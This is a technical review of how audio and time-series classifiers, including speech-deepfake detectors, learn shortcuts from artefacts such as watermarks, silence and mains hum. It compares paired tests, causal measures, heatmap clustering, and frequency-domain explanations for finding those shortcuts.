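To test a detector trained on real-world data, Müller and Debus built *WASP*, a collection of matched recordings. They generated speech with six systems, switching off any built-in watermarks, and added genuine recordings. They then made copies of each clip with different watermarks. The collection has about 7,000 clips made from some 1,400 originals in four languages.

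For each mark, they sent 100 genuine English clips from it to a commercial detector. The last column below, calculated here from their totals, gives the probability that chance alone would produce a change this one-sided, assuming they used the same 100 clips each time.

| Mark on genuine speech | Average "fakeness" score | False alarms in 100 | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 4 | – |
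| PerTh | 19.3% | 13 | 0.4–5% |
| SilentCipher | 13.1% | 10 | 3–18% |
| AudioSeal | 13.0% | 7 | 25–55% |
| WavMark | 4.3% | 0 | 13% |
| All four | 15.9% | 8 | 13–39% |

The probabilities are ranges because the totals don't show which clips changed. With PerTh, nine clips may have become false alarms while the original four stayed as they were, which gives a probability of 0.4 per cent. Or the detector may have got the original four right and 13 others wrong, which gives 5 per cent. An effect of PerTh therefore looks likely, but 100 clips are too few to measure it well, because 13 false alarms in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 8 to 21 per cent. The results for AudioSeal could easily be due to chance. Müller and Debus suggest that false alarms rise with the detector's exposure to each mark in training, but the sample is too small to support that ranking.

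No version of the commercial detector trained without marks was available as a control, so these figures alone can't distinguish a learned shortcut from a general disturbance. However, the vendor confirmed that the training data contained a large amount of speech with PerTh marks, which supports the shortcut explanation. The shortcut was weaker than in the laboratory. The detector still caught nearly all unmarked fakes, so it must have learned other signs of synthesis.

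Müller is affiliated with Resemble AI, the maker of PerTh and Chatterbox, and the research institute Fraunhofer AISEC. The Resemble AI affiliation matters for the commercial test because the vendor is unnamed and outsiders can't check its training data, although the finding does little to promote marking speech by default. Other researchers can repeat the AASIST experiment because it uses a public collection.

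### Marking both classes

In the same experiment, Müller and Debus tried a possible repair by training a third detector on the original training data plus a copy in which every recording, genuine or fake, had the PerTh mark. Half of each class was now marked, so the mark no longer predicted the label.

On unmarked test data, the new detector's EER was 14.4 per cent, close to the control's 13.8 and far below the shortcut detector's 31.2. On the internet recordings, its EER was 17.4 per cent, compared with 18.7 for the control and 27.4 for the shortcut detector. Adding the mark to genuine speech changed the new detector's false-alarm rate by less than one percentage point.

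This worked for one known mark, but Zhang and colleagues had less consistent results when they put a mixture of marks on half of the training recordings in both classes. Although one detector improved slightly on the internet recordings, its EER on unmarked ASVspoof 2021 LA recordings rose from under 1 per cent to 3.8 per cent. They also tested another detector on marks that were absent from training. With three quarters of the recordings marked, its EER was 9.9 per cent without training on marked data and 10.2 per cent with it. A gentler training procedure, designed to preserve what the detector had already learned, gave a higher EER of 11.2 per cent. Similarly, adding 50 hertz hum to both classes may not protect the motor model against a 60 hertz hum at another factory.

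### Telling a shortcut from a domain shift

When a detector fails on new recordings, it may have learned a shortcut, or the new recordings may just be harder. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, use a causal graph to separate these explanations:

$$M \rightarrow Z \rightarrow x, \qquad M \rightarrow C_d \rightarrow x, \qquad C_i \rightarrow x$$

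Here $M$ is the mechanism that produced the recording $x$, either a human voice or a particular synthesiser. $Z$ stands for traces inherent in synthesis, such as phase errors in the waveform. $C_d$ stands for incidental choices by whoever built the synthesiser or the collection, such as how much silence to keep. $C_i$ stands for outside influences, such as telephone lines, which can affect either class.

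In this scheme, a model has a shortcut if $C_d$ is correlated with the label in the training data and the model's internal representation still depends on $C_d$ given $Z$. A *domain shift* is a change in the outside influences between training and use. It can harm even a model that has learned only $Z$, and the remedy is to train on more varied conditions.

Rubio and colleagues checked the first condition by taking eleven measurements of each recording, including the length of the silences. They compared the distributions for genuine and fake speech using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and largest when they don't overlap. The length of the silences separated the classes strongly in the training and test parts of ASVspoof 2019, less in the 2021 test data, and hardly at all in the ASVspoof 5 test data, where the organisers had trimmed the silences.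 A feature that separates the classes in training but not in later collections is a good candidate for a paired test.

The comparison also showed that collecting more data can make an artefact worse. Adding the ASVspoof 5 training recordings increased the imbalance in silence because the organisers had not trimmed them.

For the second condition, Rubio and colleagues edited the test recordings and measured the relative rise in a detection cost $D$, a weighted sum of misses and false alarms at a fixed threshold:

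$$\delta = \frac{D_{\text{edited}} - D_{\text{clean}}}{D_{\text{clean}}}$$

The edits included adding four seconds of silence, adding noise, filtering frequencies and changing the volume. Each detector combined a large pretrained speech model with a smaller classifier. Those labelled RB were trained with basic noise augmentation, and those labelled DA with broader augmentation that included trimming silence. A 19 in the label means the detector was trained on ASVspoof 2019 alone, and a 24 means it was also trained on ASVspoof 5.

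Putting silence in front of the fakes gave $\delta = 63.73$ for RB-19 and 0.49 for DA-19. Rubio and colleagues conclude that the RB detectors rely on silence while the DA detectors are "fully decoupled" from it. But $\delta$ divides by the clean cost, which was close to zero for the best detectors. Multiplying it out gives a different picture:

| Detector | Clean cost | $\delta$ | Cost after the edit | Rise in cost |
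|---|---|---|---|---|
| RB-19 | 0.004 | 63.73 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| RB-19, speech model frozen | 0.109 | 1.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| DA-19 | 0.203 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| RB-24 | 0.006 | 15.60 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| DA-24 | 0.261 | −0.22 | 0.20 | −0.06 |

The scores of 63.73 and 1.43 correspond to almost the same final cost. RB-24 and DA-19 differ by a factor of 32 in $\delta$, but their costs rose by nearly the same amount. Rubio and colleagues warn about small denominators and report the clean costs for that reason, but they still base their main comparison on $\delta$.

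The absolute figures support a more modest version of the conclusion. RB-19 has the largest rise, so it appears to rely on silence. If the DA detectors serve as controls, subtracting their rises leaves about 0.15 for both the 19 and the 24 pair. They are imperfect controls because their training also included echo, background noise and telephone codecs.

The same problem affects comparisons between collections. With noise instead of silence in front of the fakes, RB-19's cost rose by about 0.26 on ASVspoof 2019 and about 0.20 on ASVspoof 2021, but its $\delta$ fell from 65.95 to 0.67, which makes it look as though the shortcut had almost stopped mattering.

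Telephone codecs, by contrast, raised the costs of RB-19 and DA-19 by similar proportions, 0.81 and 0.68. Rubio and colleagues take this similarity as the sign of a domain shift. The sign is helpful but unreliable, since two models can also degrade equally because they share a shortcut.

### When the edit damages real signal

A paired test depends on an edit that changes only the artefact. Rubio and colleagues also removed all frequencies below 2 kilohertz, which carry much of the information in speech. When they did this to both classes, $\delta$ for RB-24 was 71.43, higher than for any of the silence edits. Every detector got worse, including those trained to ignore silence. As they recognise, the filter removed evidence that a good detector needs.

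If an edit leaves both the tested model and the control close to guessing, the difference between them is small whatever they have learned, so subtracting the control's result doesn't fix the test. A large drop in the control's performance is a reason to change the edit before interpreting the result.

An edit that is too long can also spoil the test. The detectors take in 64,600 samples, about four seconds, and the added silence was 64,000 samples long. If the silence was added before the recordings were cut to length, it could have pushed out nearly all the speech. The results suggest that this did not happen, because RB-19's cost was about 0.26 with silence in front of both classes, whereas a detector with no speech to analyse should have a cost of about 1 or more.

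*The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* reports that the sound within synthetic pauses depends on how the synthesiser builds its waveform, whereas Rubio and colleagues assume that silence holds almost no traces of synthesis. Replacing existing pauses with zeros would delete the traces in them, while adding silence at the ends leaves those traces in place.

Adding an artefact is often safer than removing it, because removal can also erase evidence of a real fault. Many motors on a 50 hertz supply turn at nearly 50 revolutions a second, so an unbalanced rotor vibrates at almost the same frequency as mains hum. A filter that removes the hum can also remove the vibration that reveals the fault. The engineer can record hum from the noisy test bench with the motor off, then add it at a realistic level to recordings from a bench without hum. If the editing software also resamples or compresses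 the files, the copies without hum should go through the same processing.

### Artefacts that nobody can edit directly

Some artefacts are too entangled with the signal for a simple edit. The echo of a test room, for example, affects every part of a recording. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define a measure that covers such cases, although they tested it only on images. For a property $C$ that is present (1) or absent (0), the *causal concept effect* on a model $f$ is

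$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x) \mid do(C=1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x) \mid do(C=0)\big]$$

The symbol $do$ means setting the property and leaving everything else unchanged. If the property can be edited directly, the formula gives the first average in the paired test. Without the $do$, the formula would compare recordings that happen to have an echo with recordings that don't. If worn motors mostly ran in the echoing room, that comparison would mix the effects of echo and wear.

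An explanation method can give a high score to an artefact that the model doesn't use. Goyal and colleagues showed this with pictures of coloured bars, in which the class was the bar's direction. In one training set, 90 per cent of horizontal bars were red and 90 per cent of vertical bars were green. With enough training pictures, the network learned to ignore colour, and changing a bar's colour had no effect on the network's output. TCAV, an explanation method that looks for a concept in a network's internal activity, still gave colour the top score of 1.0.

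Where a direct edit is impossible, Goyal and colleagues train a generative model that produces an input from a hidden code and a switch for the property. They generate one version with the switch on and one with it off, then compare the classifier's outputs. The code can be random, which gives an average effect for a class, or it can come from a particular picture. Random codes gave more accurate estimates. When 99 per cent of the bars in one class and 1 per cent in the other were red, the true effect was 0.58, and the estimates were 0.59 from random codes and 0.30 from the codes of actual pictures. For objects pasted into photographs of bathrooms and showers, the true effect was 0.69 and the estimates were 0.65 and 0.35. An engineer investigating a single recording would need the less accurate version, which starts from that recording's code.

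The generative model learns from the same biased data as the classifier, so it can confuse the artefact with the label too. If nearly every worn motor echoes, removing the echo may also make the motor sound healthier. Goyal and colleagues propose two checks. Treating the label itself as the property should give a large effect, and a property assigned at random should give an effect near zero. Failing either check is a strong reason to distrust the estimate, but passing both doesn't prove it right. *CEBaB* (2022) tested leading methods for estimating the effects of concepts against real pairs of texts, and most could not beat a simple baseline.

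*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to time series. Its method learns a set of recurring patterns, changes one of them, rebuilds the series and runs the original model again. The paper proves that the method ranks the effects of two changes correctly if its errors are small enough. The proof doesn't cover the size of the effects, and checking that the errors are small enough would require the true edited series. A learned pattern may also combine an echo with part of the fault. The engineer can at least try the method on mains hum, where a paired test gives the right answer, before trusting its estimate for the echo.

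## Searching for an artefact nobody suspected

An engineer can run a paired test only for an artefact they already suspect. Someone who has never noticed the hum won't make copies of the recordings with and without it, and will probably look for something odd in heatmaps instead. But a heatmap can reveal the artefact only if the recording contains it and the engineer recognises that the highlighted part doesn't belong there.

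Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation with images in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands (for estimating bone age), X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs, and planted a signal in one class of the training images. The signal was a hospital's tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background.

To make sure that a model relied on the planted signal, they gave it a *spurious score*. They took pictures that lacked the signal and that the model had not assigned to the signal's class $c$, added the signal, and counted how many moved to that class:

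$$\text{score} = P\big(f(x^{+}) = c \;\big|\; f(x) \neq c\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the class the model assigns to a picture $x$, and $x^{+}$ is the same picture with the signal added. They called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

They then compared heatmaps using a visual similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate. For bone age, the table gives the range of scores across four attribution methods.

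| Question | Heatmaps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a known signal show up? | Spurious model on pictures with the signal, against an ideal map that marks only the signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Would an unknown signal go unnoticed? | Spurious model against normal model, on pictures without the signal | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Is there a false alarm? | Normal model against spurious model, on pictures with the signal | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

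The tag is clearly visible to someone looking for it, but the blur is barely visible. The tag result also calls for caution, because heatmaps of normal models looked moderately similar to those of models that relied on the tag (last row).

The middle row is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps do not reliably reveal an unknown signal. However, for three of the four methods, the similarity in the tag experiment was only 0.35 to 0.39, so the two models' heatmaps did differ. But heatmaps from two normal models trained separately would also differ somewhat, and engineers usually have no normal model to compare theirs with.

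A study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, addressed the practical question more directly. Participants rated a dog-breed classifier from 1 (would definitely not recommend it for use) to 5 (definitely would). Only some had been warned about spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, with warning |
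|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more doubtful about the spurious model, but people who had no warning did not reject it. Seeing the influential training pictures lowered their rating of the normal model as much as their rating of the spurious one. Only people who had the warning and saw TCAV scores rejected the spurious model. TCAV requires the user to supply examples of the concept it scores, so somebody must already suspect the tag to collect pictures of it.

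Later evidence is mixed. Clark and colleagues also found false alarms when they recreated the watermark case. In a more encouraging demonstration, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) added a small white square to the top-left corner of every car picture in the training data. On pictures without the square, the peak of a Grad-CAM heatmap still fell on that corner 92 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for a gradient map. A shortcut at a fixed position can therefore leave a trace even in explanations of clean inputs.

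### A gradient score for a fixed spike

Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings carry over to time series. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues, 2025) studies a much simpler artefact in time series. They added a small spike to the first time step of every training recording in one class, and left the other class and the test data unchanged.

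On GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements by actors with and without a prop gun, the spike reduced a network's test accuracy from 90 to 49 per cent, about the level of guessing. Ibarra and colleagues tried the same spike on 40 two-class datasets from a standard archive, and it clearly affected at least 24 of them.

Their detection method needs only the trained model and its training data. For each class $c$ and time step $t$, it averages the slope of the training loss $L$ over the $n_c$ recordings in the class, then drops the sign:

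$$\delta_{t,c} = \left|\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i \in c}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{it}}\right|$$

The score for the class is the share of the total that falls on the highest time step:

$$\mathrm{SAG}(c) = \frac{\max_t \delta_{t,c}}{\sum_t \delta_{t,c}}$$

The score is low when a network uses the whole recording, because the slopes spread out, and high when it relies on one time step, because that step takes a large share. Ibarra and colleagues raise an alarm when any class scores above 0.15. With this threshold they detected the spike in 19 of the 24 affected datasets and raised no false alarms for the 24 models trained without it.

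The absence of false alarms depends heavily on the threshold. The highest score from a model without a spike was 0.1457, just below the threshold of 0.15. With a threshold of 0.10, the method would have detected 22 of the 24 spikes and raised two false alarms. Even if 0.15 was fixed in advance, zero false alarms in 24 models is compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate of up to about 12 per cent.

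That 0.1457 came from ItalyPowerDemand, whose recordings have only 24 time steps, and shorter recordings tend to give higher scores. The score is a share of a total, so it can't fall below one divided by the number of steps. If the slopes were pure noise, independent and normally distributed, the score would be about 0.11 for 24 steps and 0.005 for 900. A single threshold is therefore too strict for some datasets and too loose for others. On Coffee, with 286 steps, the spike more than tripled the score of its class, from 0.031 to 0.112, but this still counts as a miss. It would be better to compare the score with what noise gives at the same length, although the comparison will be rough because real slopes are not independent.

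An alarm also doesn't reliably identify the affected class. In four of the datasets with a spike, the class without the spike also scored above 0.15, and in one it scored higher than the class with the spike. This makes sense if the model relies on the spike, because adding one to a recording from the other class would change the output too. The position of the peak is probably more useful than the class.

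The bigger limitation is that Ibarra and colleagues tried only one artefact, a spike at the same time step in every recording of a class. Judging by the formula, the method would probably work poorly on most others. If a loose cable caused spikes anywhere among 100 time steps, each step would receive only about a hundredth of the effect. Mains hum would be even harder to detect because recordings start at different points in its cycle. At a given time step, the slopes would be positive in some recordings and negative in others, so they would largely cancel out when averaged.

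### Sorting heatmaps into groups

Lapuschkin and colleagues took a more general approach with *Spectral Relevance Analysis* (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps of a whole class into groups so that a person need inspect only a few examples of each. It works as follows:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every example of the class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Measure the similarity of each pair, and link each heatmap to its nearest neighbours.
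4. Look for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them.
5. Inspect the groups and decide whether each reflects a sensible way of recognising the class.

For the third step, Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, give a common choice of similarity between heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$:

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

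The width $\sigma$ sets how close two heatmaps must be to count as similar. The similarities form a matrix $S$, with zeros for pairs that are not neighbours. The fourth step uses the eigenvalues of

$$L = I - D^{-1}S$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the row sums of $S$. If the heatmaps form four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues are zero. In real data the links are weak rather than absent, so the analyst looks for a few small eigenvalues followed by a jump.

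SpRAy found four groups for the horse pictures. One focused on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the copyright mark, in upright and in wide pictures. The researchers already knew about the mark, so the aeroplane result is more impressive. There, SpRAy exposed a shortcut in the deep neural network, the model that had not relied on the mark in the horse pictures. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the edges, and the network had learned to use the padding, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they inspected heatmaps of all twenty classes by hand. Engineers often pad short recordings with zeros, so the same thing could easily happen with time series.

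Delzer and Bender had far less success when they used SpRAy to label which pictures contained a confounding feature, in nine versions of five image datasets. In most versions, the rarest combination of class and feature made up only 1 per cent of 1,000 pictures. They got no usable labels for four of the nine versions. The method worked almost perfectly on artificial pictures where the feature was the brightness of the background. On faces with a watermark that varied in opacity, SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces in the bold-watermark group, but only six belonged there.

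Automatic grouping almost never worked in these tests, so Delzer and Bender drew the groups by hand on two-dimensional plots, after much trial and error with the settings. They doubt that someone who didn't know the answer could have done the same. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) also calls the number of groups a critical choice. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that another method detected a watermark shortcut better than a version of SpRAy did.

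However, their test was stricter than an audit needs to be, because an auditor needs to know that a suspicious group exists but doesn't have to label every picture correctly. Some of the failures could also have revealed real shortcuts that arose by chance in a small sample. In tissue images, SpRAy separated out pictures with a black bar across them instead of sorting by the hospital's colour cast, and it grouped faces by background colour instead of gender.

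SpRAy is weak on time series because it compares heatmaps position by position. It may not group two spikes that occur at different times, since their heatmaps hardly overlap. *Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2025) avoids this problem by clustering time steps instead of whole heatmaps. The method records a network's internal activity in several layers at each time step and groups steps with similar activity, wherever they occur. A gradient-based score then measures how much each group matters in each channel.

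In one of the artificial datasets, one class had a short bump on a noisy background and the other had only the background. The networks classified every validation example correctly, but the method indicated that they mainly detected whether the background was uninterrupted. A motor model that worked this way might classify any interruption as a fault, including a spike from a loose cable. On the original GunPoint data, without spikes, the method highlighted the arm movements already known to separate the two classes. The method works only with convolutional networks, and a person still has to interpret the groups.

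### From masked audio to named sounds

With sound, a language model can do part of the interpreting. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, built a procedure that needs only a classifier's outputs and produces a short list of sounds for each class:

1. Cut a clip into segments of 100 milliseconds, silence different combinations of them, and record how the classifier's output changes.
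2. Train a second, simpler model to predict the output from the pattern of silenced segments. Its feature importances show which segments matter.
3. Keep the top tenth of the segments and silence the rest.
4. Ask six audio-language models, which take in sound and answer in text, to describe what remains.
5. For each of the six, have a text model read the descriptions of 30 clips and propose five sounds that recur in this class and are absent from the others.
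6. Keep a sound if at least three of the six sets of descriptions lead to it.

To test the procedure, they paired five target sounds with sounds that often accompany them in a large public collection. For each pair, they trained one classifier on target clips with the accompanying sound and another on target clips without it. The second classifier can serve as the control from the paired test. The table shows how many percentage points lower each classifier's recall was on test clips without the accompanying sound than on clips with it. Recall is averaged over target and non-target clips, and the differences are calculated from the published figures.

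| Target and accompanying sound | Loss, trained with the sound | Loss, control | Difference | Sounds listed for the first classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 7.5 | −9.8 | 17.3 | Laughter, applause |
| Dog, clock | −0.6 | −3.5 | 2.9 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |
| Bird, wind | 17.6 | 8.3 | 9.3 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 13.0 | 0.6 | 12.4 | Male speech, car engine |
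| Liquid, female speech | 26.8 | 0.0 | 26.8 | Speaking, water splashing |

Bolaños and colleagues count a shortcut as learned if the loss in the first column of figures is statistically significant. Four shortcuts meet this criterion, and the procedure clearly identified three. For the fourth, wind, it listed only "continuous sound", with the minimum agreement of three out of six. It correctly listed no clock for the dog classifier, which had not learned to use the clock.

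The control makes the wind result look less like a plain failure. Almost half of the bird classifier's loss also occurred in the control, so the windy clips were probably just easier. The remaining 9.3 points could be due to chance, as each class had only 50 test clips. Still, one of the six audio-language models named wind, so the sound was audible in the segments the procedure kept. That model also found the expected sound in every other case, but an auditor couldn't have known in advance which of the six to trust.

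The procedure can also produce false leads. For the control trained on applause without laughter, it listed beep, applause, crowd noise and explosion. "Explosion" was a misdescription of the applause. The beeps were probably music that the masking had cut into short pieces, which would make them an artefact of the procedure itself. Crowd noise was present, and 21 of the 30 clips were labelled with it, but this doesn't show whether the classifier used it. Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms because they counted only the five planted sounds.

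An auditor can check such a lead with little effort before preparing a paired test. *UNMASK* (2026), which deals with text classifiers, selects examples that contain a suspicious feature but lack its usual label. If the model still predicts that label more often than when the feature is absent, the lead is worth pursuing. For applause, this means checking whether the classifier predicts applause more often for clips without applause when they contain crowd noise. For the motors, the auditor would check healthy motors with hum, if the data contain any.

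### What each search needs and can find

None of these methods needs labels for the artefact, but they differ in how much access to the model they need and which artefacts they can find. The last two columns are based partly on the experiments and partly on how the methods work, because nobody has tried all the methods on the same artefacts.

| Search | Labels and model access | Human reader | Should find | Likely to miss |
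|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient score | Class labels, gradients | Only after an alarm | Single point at a fixed time | Moving spikes, hum |
| SpRAy | Class labels, network internals | Inspects each group | Interval or padding at a fixed place | Anything that moves |
| Clustering of network activity | Internals of a convolutional network | Interprets each group | Recurring short patterns, single channels | Overall amplitude, length |
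| Audio descriptions | Class labels, outputs only | Checks the list of sounds | Audible events | Inaudible watermarks, length |

All four could miss the hum from the test bench if the motor model takes in the raw waveform. The hum is present throughout, so no time step stands out, and silencing 100 milliseconds leaves the hum in the rest of the recording. In a spectrogram, which shows the strength of each frequency over time, the same hum is a line at 50 hertz, so a heatmap over the spectrogram could at least mark it in a fixed place.

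## Choosing between explanations in time and in frequency

Hum is spread over all time steps but concentrated at one frequency, while a spike from a loose cable occupies one time step and contains a little of every frequency. An engineer looking for unknown artefacts therefore needs a heatmap over time and another over frequency.

### A sine wave in both views

Suppose a recording has eight values and contains one cycle of a sine wave, and a model measures the wave's strength:

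$$f(x) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=0}^{7} x_n \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi n}{8}\right)$$

For a wave of height 1, the output is 1. Because the model is linear, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and LRP agree if absent values count as zero. Each step's score is its value times its weight:

| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 |
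| Score | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The scores add up to 1, but no step gets more than 0.25. In one second of audio with 16,000 values, no step would get more than 0.000125. If the model responded just as strongly to a click, the click's total score of 1 would fall on a few steps, and a reader of the heatmap would see only the click.

The Fourier transform describes the same recording by the strength of each frequency in it. This recording contains only one frequency, which therefore gets the whole score of 1.

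Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, confirm this with a small, hand-built nonlinear network. One of its filters passes only frequencies below 2.5 hertz and the other only those above. When the network received waves of about 1 or 4 hertz, the time heatmap highlighted points at regular intervals in both cases, which explains little. The frequency heatmap marked the 1 hertz or 4 hertz component.

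### Carrying the scores over to frequency

Most models for raw signals take in time steps, so an attribution method can't score frequencies directly. Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, solve this without retraining the model. They put a transform $T$ and its inverse in front of it:

$$f(x) = f\big(T^{-1}(T(x))\big)$$

The two added steps cancel out, so the output stays the same. But the frequencies $T(x)$ now appear as an intermediate layer, and an attribution method can stop there and score them. With LRP, the score of frequency $k$ follows from the scores $R_n$ of the $N$ time steps:

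$$R_k = \frac{r_k}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k n}{N} + \varphi_k\right)\frac{R_n}{x_n}$$

Here $r_k$ is the strength of frequency $k$ in the recording and $\varphi_k$ is its phase, the point in the cycle where it starts. The ratio $R_n/x_n$ acts as the model's weight on step $n$. The sum measures how closely these weights rise and fall with the frequency. The total score is the same as in the time view. Software adds a small constant to the denominator because $x_n$ can be close to zero.

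The idea works with other attribution methods too. Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, treat $f(T^{-1}(\cdot))$ as a new model whose inputs are frequencies and apply existing methods to it. Kechris and colleagues derive a version of Integrated Gradients for this setting and show that it is equivalent to Vielhaben and colleagues' approach for the Fourier transform.

Taking the Fourier transform of the attribution curve is simpler but misleading. The scores in the table peak at the crest and again at the trough, so they complete two cycles while the wave completes one. Their transform has a constant part and a peak at twice the wave's frequency. For 50 hertz hum, the engineer would see a peak at 100 hertz, where many mains-powered motors vibrate. The formula avoids this error by dividing each score by the signal before the transform. *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation*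 (Rezaei, Halev and Liu, 2025) gives another reason not to transform the curve. If a short event dominates the curve, transforming it can't recover a steady frequency that barely appears in it.

### Noise on the spoken zeros

Vielhaben and colleagues tested their method on AudioMNIST, a collection of spoken digits from 60 speakers. They trained one network on the original recordings and another on a version with pink noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, added only to the zeros. Both networks were about 94 per cent accurate. When the researchers added the noise to other digits, the second network classified 98 per cent of the noisy recordings as zero, so it had learned the shortcut.

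In the time view, both networks' heatmaps for the same spoken zero spread the scores fairly evenly over the digit. The only visible difference was that the second network also gave weight to the beginning and end of the recording, where nobody was speaking. In the frequency view, the second network's scores were concentrated between 0 and 50 hertz, while the first network's followed the pitch of the voice and its multiples.

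Vielhaben and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they conclude that only the frequency view can expose such a shortcut, because scores on a silent stretch in the time view should already make an auditor suspicious. But the time view doesn't show what is wrong with the silence, and this clue is missing for a running motor, which is never silent. The comparison also uses one recording and a known artefact, so it doesn't show how often an auditor would notice the problem unprompted.

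Frequency explanations also revealed suspicious patterns that nobody had planted. One network classified speakers as male or female from the frequency content of recordings, with 98 per cent accuracy. For female speakers, some of the highest scores fell on 18 to 20 hertz, far below any human voice. A heartbeat classifier reached 95.3 per cent accuracy. For 44.3 per cent of test beats, the highest score fell on frequency zero, the recording's average level, whereas cardiologists look at the shape and timing of the beat.

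These are leads to follow up with a paired test. If every heartbeat recording has a similar offset from zero, removing that offset could disturb the classifier even if the offset doesn't help to tell the classes apart. Shifting the recordings slightly up or down would be more informative. The researchers also padded the beats to a fixed length, so the average may partly reflect how long each beat lasted.

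Kechris and colleagues used frequency-based explanations on a network that estimates heart rate from a light sensor on the wrist. In a recording where the estimate was off by 0.93 beats per minute, the importance scores were high at the heart rate and at twice that frequency. In another, where it was off by 26.78 beats per minute, the scores were high at frequencies unrelated to the heart, probably from arm movements.

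Deleting the top 3 per cent of frequencies changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 10 for the top 3 per cent of time steps and 9 for random frequencies. The comparison favours frequencies, because a pulse concentrates its energy in a few of them but spreads it over all time steps. Still, deleting the top time steps changed the estimate hardly more than deleting random frequencies.

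### Frequencies that come and go

If a fan causes hum only while it runs, a transform of the whole recording shows the hum's frequency but not when it occurred. A time-frequency view shows both, because it divides the recording into short windows and transforms each one, but short windows make the frequencies less precise. A 100-millisecond window can separate frequencies only if they are at least about 10 hertz apart, so it can't distinguish 50 hertz hum from a rotor turning 49 times a second. Separating those two takes a window of at least about one second.

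Vielhaben and colleagues measured this loss on artificial signals whose class depended on four known frequencies. The share of positive scores that fell on the right frequencies was 94 per cent with the whole recording, and 80, 67 and 36 per cent with windows of a half, a quarter and a tenth of its length. The signals were steady, so shorter windows had no benefit to offset the loss.

### When the two views disagree

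Rezaei and Liu suggest choosing the view with the sparsest heatmap, which has its scores on the fewest features. That can hide an artefact if the model also relies on something else. Rezaei and colleagues therefore propose a test for when to show both views, based on the *uncertainty principle*. If a signal of length $N$ has $N_t$ nonzero time steps and $N_f$ nonzero frequencies, then

$$N_t N_f \geq N$$

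A signal can't be confined to a few time steps and also to a few frequencies. If the time heatmap of a 1,000-step recording marks 20 steps and the frequency heatmap marks 5 frequencies, the product is 100, far below 1,000, so the two heatmaps probably show different features. The practical version of the test allows small scores at the unmarked steps and frequencies.

In one example, a network was trained to distinguish adults from newborns using heart and breathing signals. The time heatmap highlighted a short irregularity, while the frequency heatmap highlighted the average level, which differed considerably between the two groups in the training data. The average level was a likely shortcut, and an engineer who saw only the time heatmap would have missed it.

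The results depend heavily on the attribution method. The plain gradient never triggered the test. LIME triggered it for most recordings because it fits a simple model with only a few inputs, which makes its heatmaps sparse. In one example, combining 100 runs of LIME restored the whole sine wave.

A violation also doesn't prove that there are two separate features. A hum detector that receives a single click responds to the click's 50 hertz content, so the time heatmap marks one step and the frequency heatmap marks one frequency, although only one event occurred. The test is more useful as a reason to look at both heatmaps.

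### Finding a cough

The time view works best for artefacts with a definite beginning and end. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* measured how well several methods locate sounds whose timing is already known. Its five tasks were detecting the word "little", speech, music and dogs, and counting kick-drum hits.

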